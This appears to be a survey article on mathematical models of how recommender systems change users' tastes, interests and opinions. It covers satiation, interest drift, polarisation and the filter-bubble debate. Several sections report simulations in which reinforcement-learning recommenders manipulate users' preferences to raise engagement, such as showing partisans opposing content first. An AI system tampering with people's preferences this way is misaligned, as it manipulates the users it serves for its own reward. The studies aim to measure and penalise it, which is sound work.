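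Gradual changes might reduce the early losses. According to *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), curiosity depends on the information gap, which is roughly the distance between what someone knows and what a recommendation offers. Curiosity is strongest when the gap is intermediate and vanishes when it is extremely large. The gap that makes people most curious is wider for those whose recent consumption has involved wider gaps. If this is right, a platform could lead a pop listener to jazz in steps, while a feed of familiar songs would make the same listener less curious about music far from what they know.

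### Predictions that the platform makes come true

The other failure in Knight's model is that the platform treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality, when its own past recommendations have changed what users enjoy.

In the pop and jazz example, such a platform would conclude that pop has a quality of 0.5 and jazz a quality of 0. Every pop song it shows then scores 0.5, and any occasional jazz song scores about 0, both as predicted. More data would make the platform more confident in these figures, although both genres would score 0.875 in a balanced feed.

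Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform's predictions are accurate for its current recommendation policy but would be wrong if it changed that policy. Incomplete learning in the basic model is a milder problem because the platform's estimates there still reflect its uncertainty. Here, the platform can assign certainty to a wrong estimate, even for the genre it shows most.

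Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a variant that Knight calls straddling. The platform switches between two options. It shows a good one so often that the user gets sick of it, and a mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. It never learns that the user would enjoy the good one again after a longer break.

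For example, the platform might offer easy listening instead of jazz, and this user's enjoyment of easy listening is always 0.6, however familiar it is. When repetition lowers the user's enjoyment of pop below 0.6, the platform switches to easy listening. Pop soon recovers to 0.6 and the platform switches back. It settles at about 95% pop and 5% easy listening, and estimates the quality of both as 0.6. A feed with 32% easy listening would let enjoyment of pop recover to 0.88 and raise average enjoyment across the feed to 0.79. A platform that modelled the effects of familiarity correctly but maximised only the next round's enjoyment would also get stuck at 5% easy listening.

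Errors of this kind can be stable. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) proves this in a different setting, in which society has a fixed, mistaken view of someone's ability and tries to learn how productive their effort is. If society underestimates ability, it comes to overestimate the productivity of effort. Its beliefs have a single equilibrium and return to it after small disturbances. If the original mistake is small enough, the results society observes never contradict its beliefs.

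The two failures need different remedies. A platform that accounts for familiarity but is too impatient needs to run longer tests. One that mistakes familiarity for quality also needs to record how much of each style it has shown a user, and to treat the user's current tastes as partly a result of that exposure. Knight recommends both remedies, along with more exploration than seems worthwhile in the short run.

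### Why prediction errors can help

Knight finds that moderate errors in a platform's predictions can make users better off in the long run. As errors increase, welfare, meaning users' total discounted enjoyment, first rises and then falls. Occasional errors give users a break from overplayed content and let them get used to unfamiliar content, but too many waste the platform's information. According to Dolan, Knight checked the mathematical results with 1,000 simulated trials and found that the benefit of errors was clearer with three or more items than with two.

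The cause is easier to see if the pop and jazz example includes a third genre that the user will never enjoy, such as novelty songs. The platform picks a share of its recommendations at random from all three genres. For the rest, it shows whichever genre currently earns the most, which is pop.

| Share picked at random | Enjoyment of a pop song | Enjoyment of a jazz song | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
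| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Average enjoyment peaks at 0.675, when about 39% of recommendations are random. When 30% are random, more than four-fifths of the gain comes from playing pop less often, and the remainder comes from the jazz songs themselves. Even if the user could never learn to like jazz either, filling a fifth of the feed with songs they don't enjoy at all would raise average enjoyment from 0.50 to 0.64. The benefit of errors in this example therefore depends mostly on boredom and hardly at all on acquired taste.

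Random recommendations help here only because users get bored. If enjoyment stayed at 0.9 once familiarity passed 0.6, an all-pop feed would give an enjoyment of 0.9, and every random recommendation would lower the average.

Random errors are also a poor way to build a taste, because people need concentrated exposure to acquire one and random errors scatter it. Suppose the user could come to enjoy jazz twice as much as pop at the same level of familiarity. Random picks would have to make up more than half the feed before jazz earned more than pop and the platform began to favour it. If the platform showed only jazz, jazz would overtake pop in about 11 weeks, assuming as before that familiarity moves halfway to its new level in a year.

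The result also depends on errors being the only source of variety. A platform that maximised long-run enjoyment would choose the equal split of pop and jazz and earn 0.875, which errors would only lower. Salvador similarly notes that a platform could introduce variety deliberately rather than rely on errors. Knight's result is best read as a criticism of accurate predictions that serve a short-sighted or mistaken goal, not as a reason to prefer inaccurate predictions in general.

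Errors matter so much in Knight's model partly because the platform controls everything the user hears. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s. Knight argues that a modern algorithm would have tested it on disco and funk listeners, measured low engagement and stopped recommending it. But by Knight's own account, radio stations run by people were also reluctant to play hip-hop for years, and it took two decades to become the top-selling genre in America. It survived because people could hear it elsewhere. Similarly, a user who hears jazz at a friend's house can become familiar with it even if the platform never recommends it again.

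### What evidence there is

Knight's model is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet tested on a real platform what it predicts about how tastes form. As Dolan notes, an experiment would need to run for years to capture a full cycle of growing appreciation and boredom. Historical data might be more practical. If the model is right, people should have started to tire of genres faster after streaming services introduced highly targeted recommendations. Salvador describes another test Knight proposes, comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones. The model predicts that playlists optimised for short-term engagement will be narrower and bore listeners sooner.

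In the large Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, better recommendations raised engagement and made users rely on recommendations more. These results are compatible with Knight's model, because the model also predicts that accuracy raises engagement in the short run, and because the shift in plays that Aridor and colleagues report is a change in aggregate diversity.

The inverted U is better supported than what Knight derives from it. The evidence for the inverted U comes largely from studies of how people respond to music as it becomes familiar. For a platform to get trapped, a stale favourite must also keep drawing more engagement than unfamiliar content, and tastes must take longer to form than the platform's tests last. Whether these conditions hold could easily differ between songs, which people may tire of within weeks, and whole genres, which they may enjoy for decades.

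## Interests that grow with exposure

When enjoyment follows an inverted U, repetition eventually makes a genre stale, which limits how much a platform gains by narrowing a feed. In another family of models, the more a platform shows people something they like, the more they like it, with no turning point. A narrow feed then reinforces itself, and a platform that plans ahead can also raise engagement by changing what people like.

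### How clicks change interest

Jiang and colleagues give each item or category a level of interest μ, which can be any number. The user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so a μ of 0 means a 50% click rate and a μ of 2 means 88%. Each time the platform shows the item, interest changes by a fixed step δ:

μ_next = μ + δ after a click

μ_next = μ − δ after a skip

Interest in everything else stays the same.

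Suppose δ is 0.01 and a user initially clicks on 62% of chess videos (μ = 0.5). Clicks outnumber skips, so the user's interest tends to rise, which makes clicks even more frequent. After about 430 chess videos, the click rate reaches 95%. A user who starts at 38% loses interest and ends up clicking on almost none.

When a user's initial click rate is close to 50%, chance largely determines whether their interest grows or disappears. A user who starts with a click rate of 52.5% on chess has about an 84% chance of becoming ever keener on it and a 16% chance of losing interest altogether. An unlucky user in this model stops enjoying the topic, whereas incomplete learning deprives an unlucky user of a topic they would still enjoy.

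Some items can have a negative δ, so a click lowers interest and a skip raises it. Interest in these items is self-correcting and stays close to μ = 0.

### When interest becomes extreme

Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

and strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

where ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ is the distance between the user's current and initial interests across all items. Under weak degeneracy, interest sometimes goes arbitrarily far from its starting point but may keep coming back. Under strong degeneracy, it goes away for good.

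Their two main theorems concern one item that the platform shows over and over again, so they describe the user and not the recommender. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that interest fails to rise after one showing, when its current level is μ. The first theorem states that interest is weakly degenerate if there is a threshold μ° such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°

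plus a continuity condition, which rules out changes that become vanishingly small. In words, interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling.

The second theorem also assumes that no single change in interest exceeds some fixed size c and that, for some ε > 0, the average change is above ε whenever interest is high enough and below −ε whenever it is low enough. Interest then tends to plus or minus infinity, so the click rate tends to 100% or 0%.

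The first theorem's conditions are so mild that meeting them is little evidence of an echo chamber. Even a self-correcting item meets them. With δ = −0.01, interest nearly always stays within 0.3 of zero and would take more than 10²⁰ showings on average to reach 1, but the item still counts as weakly degenerate because interest would eventually get there. The second theorem describes an echo chamber, but it assumes the essential point, that strong interest grows on average.

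This dependence is clear in a simpler version of the model, where interest μ follows μ_next = (1 + k)μ + b. Interest grows exponentially when k is positive. When k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k, whatever the recommender does.

### A simulation of five recommenders

Jiang and colleagues then simulate a user with 100 items, five of which the platform shows at each of 5,000 steps. They draw initial interests evenly from −1 to 1 and each item's δ evenly from −0.01 to 0.01. They compare five recommenders:

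- **Random** picks five items at random.
- **Oracle** knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest.
- **Optimal Oracle** shows the five items with the largest δ.
- **UCB** (upper confidence bound) ranks items by their observed click rate plus a bonus for those it has rarely shown, and starts by showing every item once.
- **Thompson sampling** draws a plausible click rate for each item from its current beliefs and shows the five highest draws.

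Both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most reinforced items under every recommender except Random. Interests changed fastest by far under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random.

Oracle would show only the user's five favourite items even if tastes were fixed, but drift makes this narrowing harder to undo. Suppose a user clicks on 71% of football videos and 60% of chess videos, and δ is 0.002 for football. After 1,000 football videos, the click rate for football is about 89%, while chess is still at 60%. Showing a chess video instead of a football video now loses the platform 0.29 expected clicks, up from 0.11. The user would also prefer the football feed, so a satisfaction survey at that point would not reveal that their tastes had changed.

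### Accuracy, randomness and the speed of narrowing

Three of Jiang and colleagues' findings are easy to misreport.

They argue that an accurate model that always shows the user's current favourites makes interests degenerate fastest. This depends on their "surfacing assumption" that the items with the fastest-growing interest have already reached the top of the user's list. In the football example, suppose δ for chess is 0.01, five times as large as for football. An accurate greedy platform with one slot never shows chess, so it never triggers the faster change in interest. For the same reason, interests degenerated faster under Optimal Oracle than under Oracle in the simulation.

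Random exploration can therefore speed up narrowing. If the platform shows some chess videos because of errors in its estimates, the user's interest in chess can grow until it overtakes their interest in football, and the platform then concentrates on chess, the more malleable interest. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to Oracle's estimates, interests degenerated faster with a small amount of noise than with none. Increasing the noise beyond that slowed the degeneration.

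A user's interests become more extreme even when the platform chooses items entirely at random, which makes the feed as varied as possible. Random selection shows each of the 100 items once every 20 steps on average, so the chess click rate would take about 8,500 steps to rise from 62% to 95%, compared with about 430 if the platform always showed chess. The simulation's 5,000 steps are still enough to raise it to about 83%.

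### Why the pool of items has to keep growing

If interest in an item degenerates whenever the platform keeps showing it, the remedy is to limit how many times each item is shown. Such a limit requires the pool of items to grow at least in proportion to time. For example, a platform that fills five slots at each step and shows no item more than 50 times needs, on average, at least one new item every ten steps.

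Jiang and colleagues write that, with slower growth, some item must appear infinitely often, which is slightly too strong. A platform could eventually retire every item, but the number of times it shows an item before retiring it would have to rise without limit, so interest in successive items could still become more and more extreme.

Other simulations used growing pools and ran for 10,000 steps. The following table gives how often the Random recommender would show each of the original 100 items, to show how growth protects interests.

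| Growth of the pool | Items after 10,000 steps | Average showings of each original item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 |
| With the square root of time | 600 | 128 |
| In proportion to time | 50,100 | 6 |

In the simulation, Random and UCB stopped degenerating even with square-root growth, while Thompson sampling stopped only with proportional growth. But Random succeeded with square-root growth because the simulation was short. The number of showings keeps rising and would pass 1,000 after about 300,000 steps. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate because they show new items only if those items outrank the current favourites.

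A growing pool is a realistic remedy for individual videos or songs, since users upload new ones all the time, but much less so for categories, because platforms do not add new topics in proportion to time. If watching football makes someone keener on football in general, new football videos do not slow the change.

### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise this model because it treats items as unrelated and because its theorems assume that the platform shows each item infinitely often, without explaining how the platform chooses items. They instead study matrix factorisation, a common method that represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers, u and x. The system gives each item a score s = u·x and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It shows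 items at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so a higher β means more exploitation.

The user's true probability of liking an item differs from the prediction by

γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is, and α is the distance from the prediction to 1 (or to 0, if the score is negative). The function r is positive for items the system scores positively and negative for the rest. Its magnitude shrinks for extreme scores, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions rarely change them.

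With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. Likes exceed the prediction, so the system raises the score. The true chance rises too, so the next prediction is again too low. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, u can stay constant only at u = 0, where the user is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, u gets longer at every step. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score moves further from zero.

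The simulations used synthetic items, film ratings and song ratings. Predicted probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations became concentrated on the items most similar to the user's initial taste. Both effects were stronger for more impressionable users.

These results rest on the unusually strong assumption that users' true tastes are always slightly more extreme than the system's estimate of them, even for items they have never seen. In this model, a user's taste moves whenever the estimate does, even if the system raised a score by mistake, so the system's error never disappears.

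### Policies that hold preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste p and each item q as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for an item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. After the platform shows q, taste becomes

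p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

so it moves towards items the user likes and away from items they dislike. The step size η sets how far.

If a user likes an item even slightly, showing it repeatedly turns their taste towards it. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between their taste and the item by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60 degrees from an item has an affinity of 0.5 for it, which rises to 0.83 after ten showings and above 0.99 after thirty. Their affinity for topics at right angles to the item falls, because the arrow representing their taste has a fixed length. In Jiang and colleagues' model, showing one item doesn't reduce interest in others, because interest changes only in what the platform shows.

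Maximising affinity is then almost trivial. Users come to like whatever the platform shows, as long as they didn't dislike it at first, so the platform hardly needs to learn what they like best. In this example, it loses about 4.5 units of affinity in total compared with showing a perfect match every time, whether the user stays for 100 rounds or a million. Dean and Morgenstern warn of "mode collapse", in which people with different tastes converge on the nearest available item.

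They therefore consider a different objective, keeping the user's taste close to where it began. Repeating the closest available item fails, because taste still moves all the way to it. A random mixture can succeed. Suppose a user's taste lies exactly between jazz and folk, 30 degrees from each. If the platform shows each half the time, the two pulls cancel out. The general rule is to choose probabilities α_i such that the initial taste is the dominant eigenvector of

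Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ

which is the direction that the mixture reinforces most.

This works only if suitable items exist. If jazz and folk were each 50 degrees from the user's taste, the same even mixture would eventually make the user like one and dislike the other. The guarantee also requires the step size to shrink over time, as it would if people became less impressionable, because with a constant step size taste keeps fluctuating. The platform also has to know the user's initial taste or infer it from responses that are themselves changing that taste.

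The mixture also yields less engagement. In the jazz and folk example, average affinity stays at 0.87, whereas repeating jazz would eventually raise it to 1, so a platform that maximises engagement would repeat jazz. The stationary policy gives the user a more varied feed, but by design it prevents new tastes from forming, including ones the user might be glad to acquire.

### What planning ahead adds

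A patient platform would consider how each recommendation changes future clicks. In the football and chess example, it compares football, whose 71% click rate grows slowly, with chess, whose 60% click rate grows quickly. Over 1,000 rounds, football earns about 803 clicks and chess about 889. The platform prefers chess only if it looks more than about 400 rounds ahead.

The platform accepts fewer clicks now to change the user's interests and get more clicks later. Exploration also gives up clicks now for more later, but it does so to learn click rates, and this platform already knows both. The feed is no more varied as a result, since the platform shows chess every time.

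Planning does not always lead to a single category. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, model a user whose general willingness to engage, q, depends on what they have seen:

q_next = (1 − λ)q + λb

Showing an item yields a reward of r·q, where r is the item's immediate appeal and q is the user's current willingness to engage. Each item also has a value b, the level q would reach if the platform showed only that item. Suppose λ is 1, so that q equals the b of the last item shown. Clickbait has r = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and good documentaries have r = 0.5 and b = 1. A myopic platform always shows clickbait and earns 0.27 per round. Showing only documentaries earns 0.5, and alternating the two earns 0.525, because each documentary restores the user's willingness before the next piece of clickbait. Khosravi and colleagues prove that with λ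 = 1 the best sequence never cycles through more than two options, however many are available.

### Recommenders that gain by shifting tastes

Platforms can plan ahead with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise total reward over a long period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that this training rewards policies that move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In their simulation, each user's taste is a point on a circle, and users at some points choose more predictably. A platform can satisfy predictable users more reliably, so it gains by moving everyone's tastes towards those points.

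They trained myopic and long-horizon policies and scored the items users chose against users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained policies to maximise the sum of the three scores, which penalises shifts in taste.

| Score by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
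| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy produced the most engagement, but users ended up with items that had no value by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, more than the "slightly lower engagement" that Carroll and colleagues describe. Even so, engagement was only 8% lower than under the ordinary myopic policy. They chose a setting in which manipulation increases engagement, and they note that this is not true of all real settings.

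Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They say a policy exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

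In one simulation, a platform makes 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing content from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's content, up to a 75% chance. The trained policy first identified which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and later switched to left-wing posts. The policy tampered with the preferences of every type of user except centrists.

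Showing a user posts they are unlikely to click on can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get an expected 12 clicks. If showing n right-wing posts first is enough to raise the 40% to 75%, following them with 30 − n left-wing posts gets an expected 0.1n + 0.75(30 − n) clicks, which exceeds 12 whenever n is 16 or less.

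### Polarised opinions and varied feeds

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the platform polarises people by showing them opposing views. A measure of individual diversity would therefore improve while users' opinions became more extreme. Polarised opinions and restricted exposure to content are separate outcomes, so a model that predicts one need not predict the other.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, assume the opposite reaction, that people move towards whatever they see. A user's opinion x, between 0 and 1, changes according to

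x_next = (1 − α)x + αr

where r is the stance of the recommended content. The platform shows r = 1 to users above 0.5 and r = 0 to the rest, so opinions that start near the middle separate towards the two extremes. With probability ε, it instead shows content with a random stance.

The simulations followed 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 runs for each value of ε. As ε rose, polarisation and engagement (measured as x·r) both fell. The model's formulas give the long-run size of this trade-off if each item moves opinions only slightly and the two groups are equally large.

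| Share of random content (ε) | Gap between the groups' average opinions | Average engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

But the platform in this model does not maximise engagement. Since engagement is x·r, every user, including those with opinions below 0.5, engages most with content at r = 1. Showing it to everyone would pull all opinions to 1 and raise average engagement to 1, twice the average under the polarising rule, with no polarisation and no variety. The trade-off therefore comes from matching content to people's existing leanings, and would not constrain a platform that planned ahead. De Pasquale and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it offends them, which x·r does not capture.

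*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) presents a more detailed simulation, in which users' initial opinions limit how far their views can drift. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and each new opinion is a weighted average of the user's current opinion, the content they have just watched and their initial opinion. If the initial opinion has a weight of 10%, a user who starts at 0.1 can never go above 0.91, however much extreme content they watch. If the weight is 80%, the limit is 0.28.

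The simulation followed 500 users over 1,000 steps, with 21 possible stances. More exploitation brought more likes and longer viewing. In a population that began mostly neutral, it also made opinions more polarised, raising their average distance from the mean by about 34% at high levels of exploitation. In a population that was already polarised, opinions ended up closer together than they began. In one run, a mildly positive piece of content went viral, and the platform showed it to everyone from about step 800. Opinions converged around it, so the population was not polarised even though individual diversity had collapsed.

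*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models a platform that chooses recommendations to optimise a weighted mix of goals. The objective rewards engagement and penalises polarisation and large departures from the opinions people would hold without recommendations. The system is stable under certain conditions on the weights, but rewarding engagement too heavily can destabilise it.

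In a one-user example, the platform minimises the cost x² − 2g·x·r + r², where x is the user's opinion, r is the recommended content and g is the weight on engagement. If g is below 1, the cost is never negative and the platform has no reason to push opinions to extremes. If g is above 1, setting r equal to x gives a cost of −2(g − 1)x², which falls without limit as both grow. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) finds that, once the cost can be negative, an optimal policy may be unstable or may not exist. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the cost is always positive away from zero, which guarantees a single best steady state. In practice opinions and content are bounded, so a platform that overweights engagement would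 push users to the end of the scale.

### What evidence would establish the drift

Each of these models assumes a rule for how exposure changes interest, and its conclusions follow largely from that rule. If repeated exposure made strong interests fade slightly, as in the linear model with k between −2 and 0, interests would stabilise under the same recommenders. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders cause undesirable or manipulative shifts in practice.

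Data on narrowing feeds cannot show whether interests grow with exposure, because a platform that learns optimally about fixed tastes also narrows the feed. The click rate within a category can also rise without any change in tastes, either because the platform has learnt which videos to pick or because less interested users have left.

A convincing test would randomly assign some users to see more of a category for several months, then show everyone the same items and compare their responses. The second stage is essential because differences during the first could simply reflect different content. It would have to last long enough to show whether the effect persists after the extra exposure ends. A lasting rise in interest among people who already liked the category, and a lasting fall among those who disliked it, would support Jiang and colleagues' assumption. A rise in both groups would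 look more like acquired taste, and a temporary fall would be satiation.

Exposure may also help users discover a taste they already had. Researchers could distinguish this from a change in taste by studying people who know the category well and so have little left to discover.

If interests changed as fast as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, such an experiment would not need to be large. With δ = 0.01, 100 extra chess videos would raise a 60% click rate to about 66%. Around 1,100 independent responses in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But researchers would have to analyse categories separately, because δ is negative as often as positive in the simulation. The average effect over all categories would be close to zero even though individual interests were changing a great deal.

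Experiments on advertising are a partial precedent. Khosravi and colleagues describe work published in 2015 by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who showed randomly chosen users a different mix of ads and tracked how their click rate changed relative to a control group. The change followed a curve of the form a(1 − e^(−bt)), so exposure altered behaviour only up to a limit. The effect was on people's general willingness to click on ads, not their taste for a particular topic.

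In an experiment at Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the platform multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while a similar number served as controls. The treated users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the platform had been showing these users more borderline content than was good for engagement. It doesn't show that exposure had changed their tastes, because the same result would occur if their tastes had stayed fixed and the system had overestimated how much they wanted to see this content.

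## What users would choose and learn without recommendations

The models so far describe users who see only what a platform shows them. But a recommender narrows the range of content someone consumes only if they would have consumed more widely without it, and people choosing for themselves may also stick to what they know.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) simulate that baseline in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. They wanted to explain why, in a field study of the film website MovieLens (covered in a later section), even people who did not follow recommendations watched a narrower range of films over time.

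### How people narrow their own choices

In the model, 200 items are arranged on a circle, with similar items next to each other. A user consumes 20 of them, one at a time and without repeats, and learns each item's exact value by consuming it. The values of two items d steps apart have a correlation of ρ^d, so a user who tries one item also learns something about similar ones. The user always picks the untried item with the highest expected utility, without planning ahead.

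Aridor and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with four items. Each has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. The user tries one item and finds it is worth y.

| Remaining items | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The two neighbours | 0.5y | 0.75 |
| The item opposite | 0.25y | 0.94 |

If y is 0.5, the neighbours have an expected value of 0.25 and the opposite item 0.125, so the user stays close to the first choice. If y is −0.5, those values become −0.25 and −0.125, and a user who cares only about expected value moves to the other side of the circle.

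A risk-averse user may stay near an item even after disliking it. This user values an item at its expected value minus ½γ times its variance, where γ measures risk aversion. The neighbours have a lower expected value than the opposite item but also a lower variance, so the user prefers them if γ is above 4/3. In general, the threshold is 2|y|/[ρ(1 + ρ)], which falls as neighbouring items become more alike and is about 0.58 when ρ is 0.9.

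Uncertainty raises an option's Gittins index, but a risk-averse user who thinks only about the next film treats it as a cost.

### Wider for each person, more alike across people

In the full simulation, each item's value is the sum of a personal component and a common one, which reflects how much people in general value the item. The recommender is given the common component of every item, but not the personal one. It combines this information with the user's own beliefs to make a personalised recommendation. Aridor and colleagues compare this recommender with no recommendations and with an "oracle" that has exact information about what each user will enjoy.

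Whenever ρ was between 0 and 1, users without recommendations consumed the least varied items, and their successive choices tended to get closer together over time. Recommendations reduced this effect because users could find out that a distant item was good without having tried anything near it. Under the oracle, successive choices moved further apart over time. When ρ was 0, trying one item taught users nothing about its neighbours, and individual diversity was the same in all three cases.

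Recommendations also made users' choices more alike, because everyone received the same information about the common component. The overlap between users' choices was highest with recommendations, lower with the oracle, and lowest without recommendations. Recommendations therefore made choices more similar than users' tastes justified.

A shrinking range of consumption is therefore not evidence of a filter bubble, since the range might have shrunk faster without the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated users, for example, narrowed their consumption even when they ignored recommendations. But the recommender in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* gives users honest information and does not maximise engagement. A platform that hides niche content to protect its click rate would not necessarily widen anyone's range.

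Aridor and colleagues measure welfare as the average value of the items a user consumed. Without recommendations, risk-neutral users with more varied consumption had lower welfare on average. They had jumped around the circle because they kept disliking what they tried, while luckier users found something good and stayed near it. With recommendations, diversity and welfare were unrelated for risk-neutral users. They were positively related for very risk-averse users, because the extra information helped these users explore.

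Recommendations raised welfare overall, but by less when ρ was high, because users could then learn more from their own experience. For example, someone who loved *John Wick* can guess that they will like the sequel, so recommending it adds little, however accurate the prediction.

### Variety within and between users

Anwar and colleagues measure the two kinds of diversity separately. Their model places genres on a line. A user with preference p who consumes an item of quality q and genre g gets a utility of

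q − |p − g|.

Most users and most items are near the middle of the line. Users know their own preferences but have rough estimates of each item's quality and genre, and they combine these estimates with any information from the system. In the simulations, 1,000 users each chose one item per round for 100 rounds, and five new items arrived every round.

The table shows how each system changes the variance of genres within each user's consumption and between users' averages, compared with no recommendations.

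| What the system tells users | Within-user diversity | Between-user diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Each item's true genre | Lower | Higher |
| True genre and true quality | Lower | Higher |
| True quality | Higher | Lower |
| How many people have consumed the item | Little change | Much lower |
| The same count, weighted towards similar users | Little change | Much lower |
| Both counts | Little change | Much lower |
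| How popular the item is for its genre ("binned consumption") | Much higher | Lower |
| Whether the item is among the top 25% by quality and distance from the mainstream ("skewed top pick") | Higher | Higher |

The three systems based on past consumption are the most realistic. They favour mainstream items because most users are near the middle and consume the items there, which raises those items' counts further. Average within-user diversity stays almost unchanged, but only because the narrower range consumed by mainstream users is offset by a wider range among niche users. The system widens niche users' consumption by drawing them towards blockbusters.

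Anwar and colleagues proposed the last two systems in the table themselves. Binned consumption gave users about as much utility as the systems based on past consumption. Skewed top pick was the only system to raise both kinds of diversity, but users consumed lower-quality items under it, so they got about as much utility as with no recommendations.

Perfect information widens each person's consumption in Aridor and colleagues' model but narrows it in Anwar and colleagues', probably because users make different mistakes without it. In the first model, they rely too heavily on what they have already tried, so better information leads them to good items elsewhere. In the second, they misjudge genres at random and stray from their preferences, so better information keeps them closer to what they like. Whether a recommender narrows someone's range therefore depends partly on which of these mistakes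 that person would otherwise make.

### What users learn about their own tastes

People also discover their tastes by consuming things, and following a recommender changes what they discover. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, compare a self-exploring user, who chooses alone, with a dependent user, who always follows the recommendation. Both start unsure how much they care about each product feature, and update their beliefs after each product they consume. The recommender has the same objective as the user, so any harm comes from dependence, not from a conflict of interest.

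Users can see some features of an item, such as a film's length, before choosing it, but they discover others, such as a surprise ending, only while consuming it. A user exploring without recommendations can choose only by the visible features. The recommender can also predict the effect of the hidden ones, because it has data on how other people responded.

Let g be the average difference in utility between the best item and the item that looks best from its visible features. Even a self-exploring user who knows their own tastes perfectly loses g in every period, or gT over T periods. Rafieian and Zuo show that following the recommender therefore raises total welfare by at least

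gT − √(2σ²rHT).

Here σ² is the variance of random noise in enjoyment, r is the number of underlying factors the recommender uses to describe items, and H is the entropy of its initial probability distribution over which item is best for the user. The gain grows in proportion to time, while the loss from the recommender's own learning grows only with the square root of time.

With 1,000 films and a recommender that initially knows nothing about the user, the formula guarantees a gain after about 550 films if g is half a star, and after about 140 if g is a full star. These figures use σ = 0.5 and r = 40, values based on earlier work on film recommendation.

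The theorem assumes that the best item is always available and just as enjoyable every time, but real users run out of good matches. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) found that personalisation on an education platform benefited users mostly in their first weeks, and less as they exhausted the content that suited them best.

### Counterfactual regret

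To measure what dependence costs, Rafieian and Zuo define counterfactual regret, the regret a user would incur by choosing alone with the knowledge they have gained so far:

Counterfactual regret = E[ Σ (u(best item) − u(item the user would choose alone)) ]

Ordinary regret in each period is the value of the best available item minus the value of the item the user actually consumed. Counterfactual regret replaces the consumed item with the one the user would have chosen if the recommender were missing for that period only. Suppose the best film available is worth 5 stars to a user, the recommender picks one worth 4.6 and the user would have picked one worth 3.9. Regret for that period is 0.4 and counterfactual regret is 1.1. The two are always equal for a self-exploring user.

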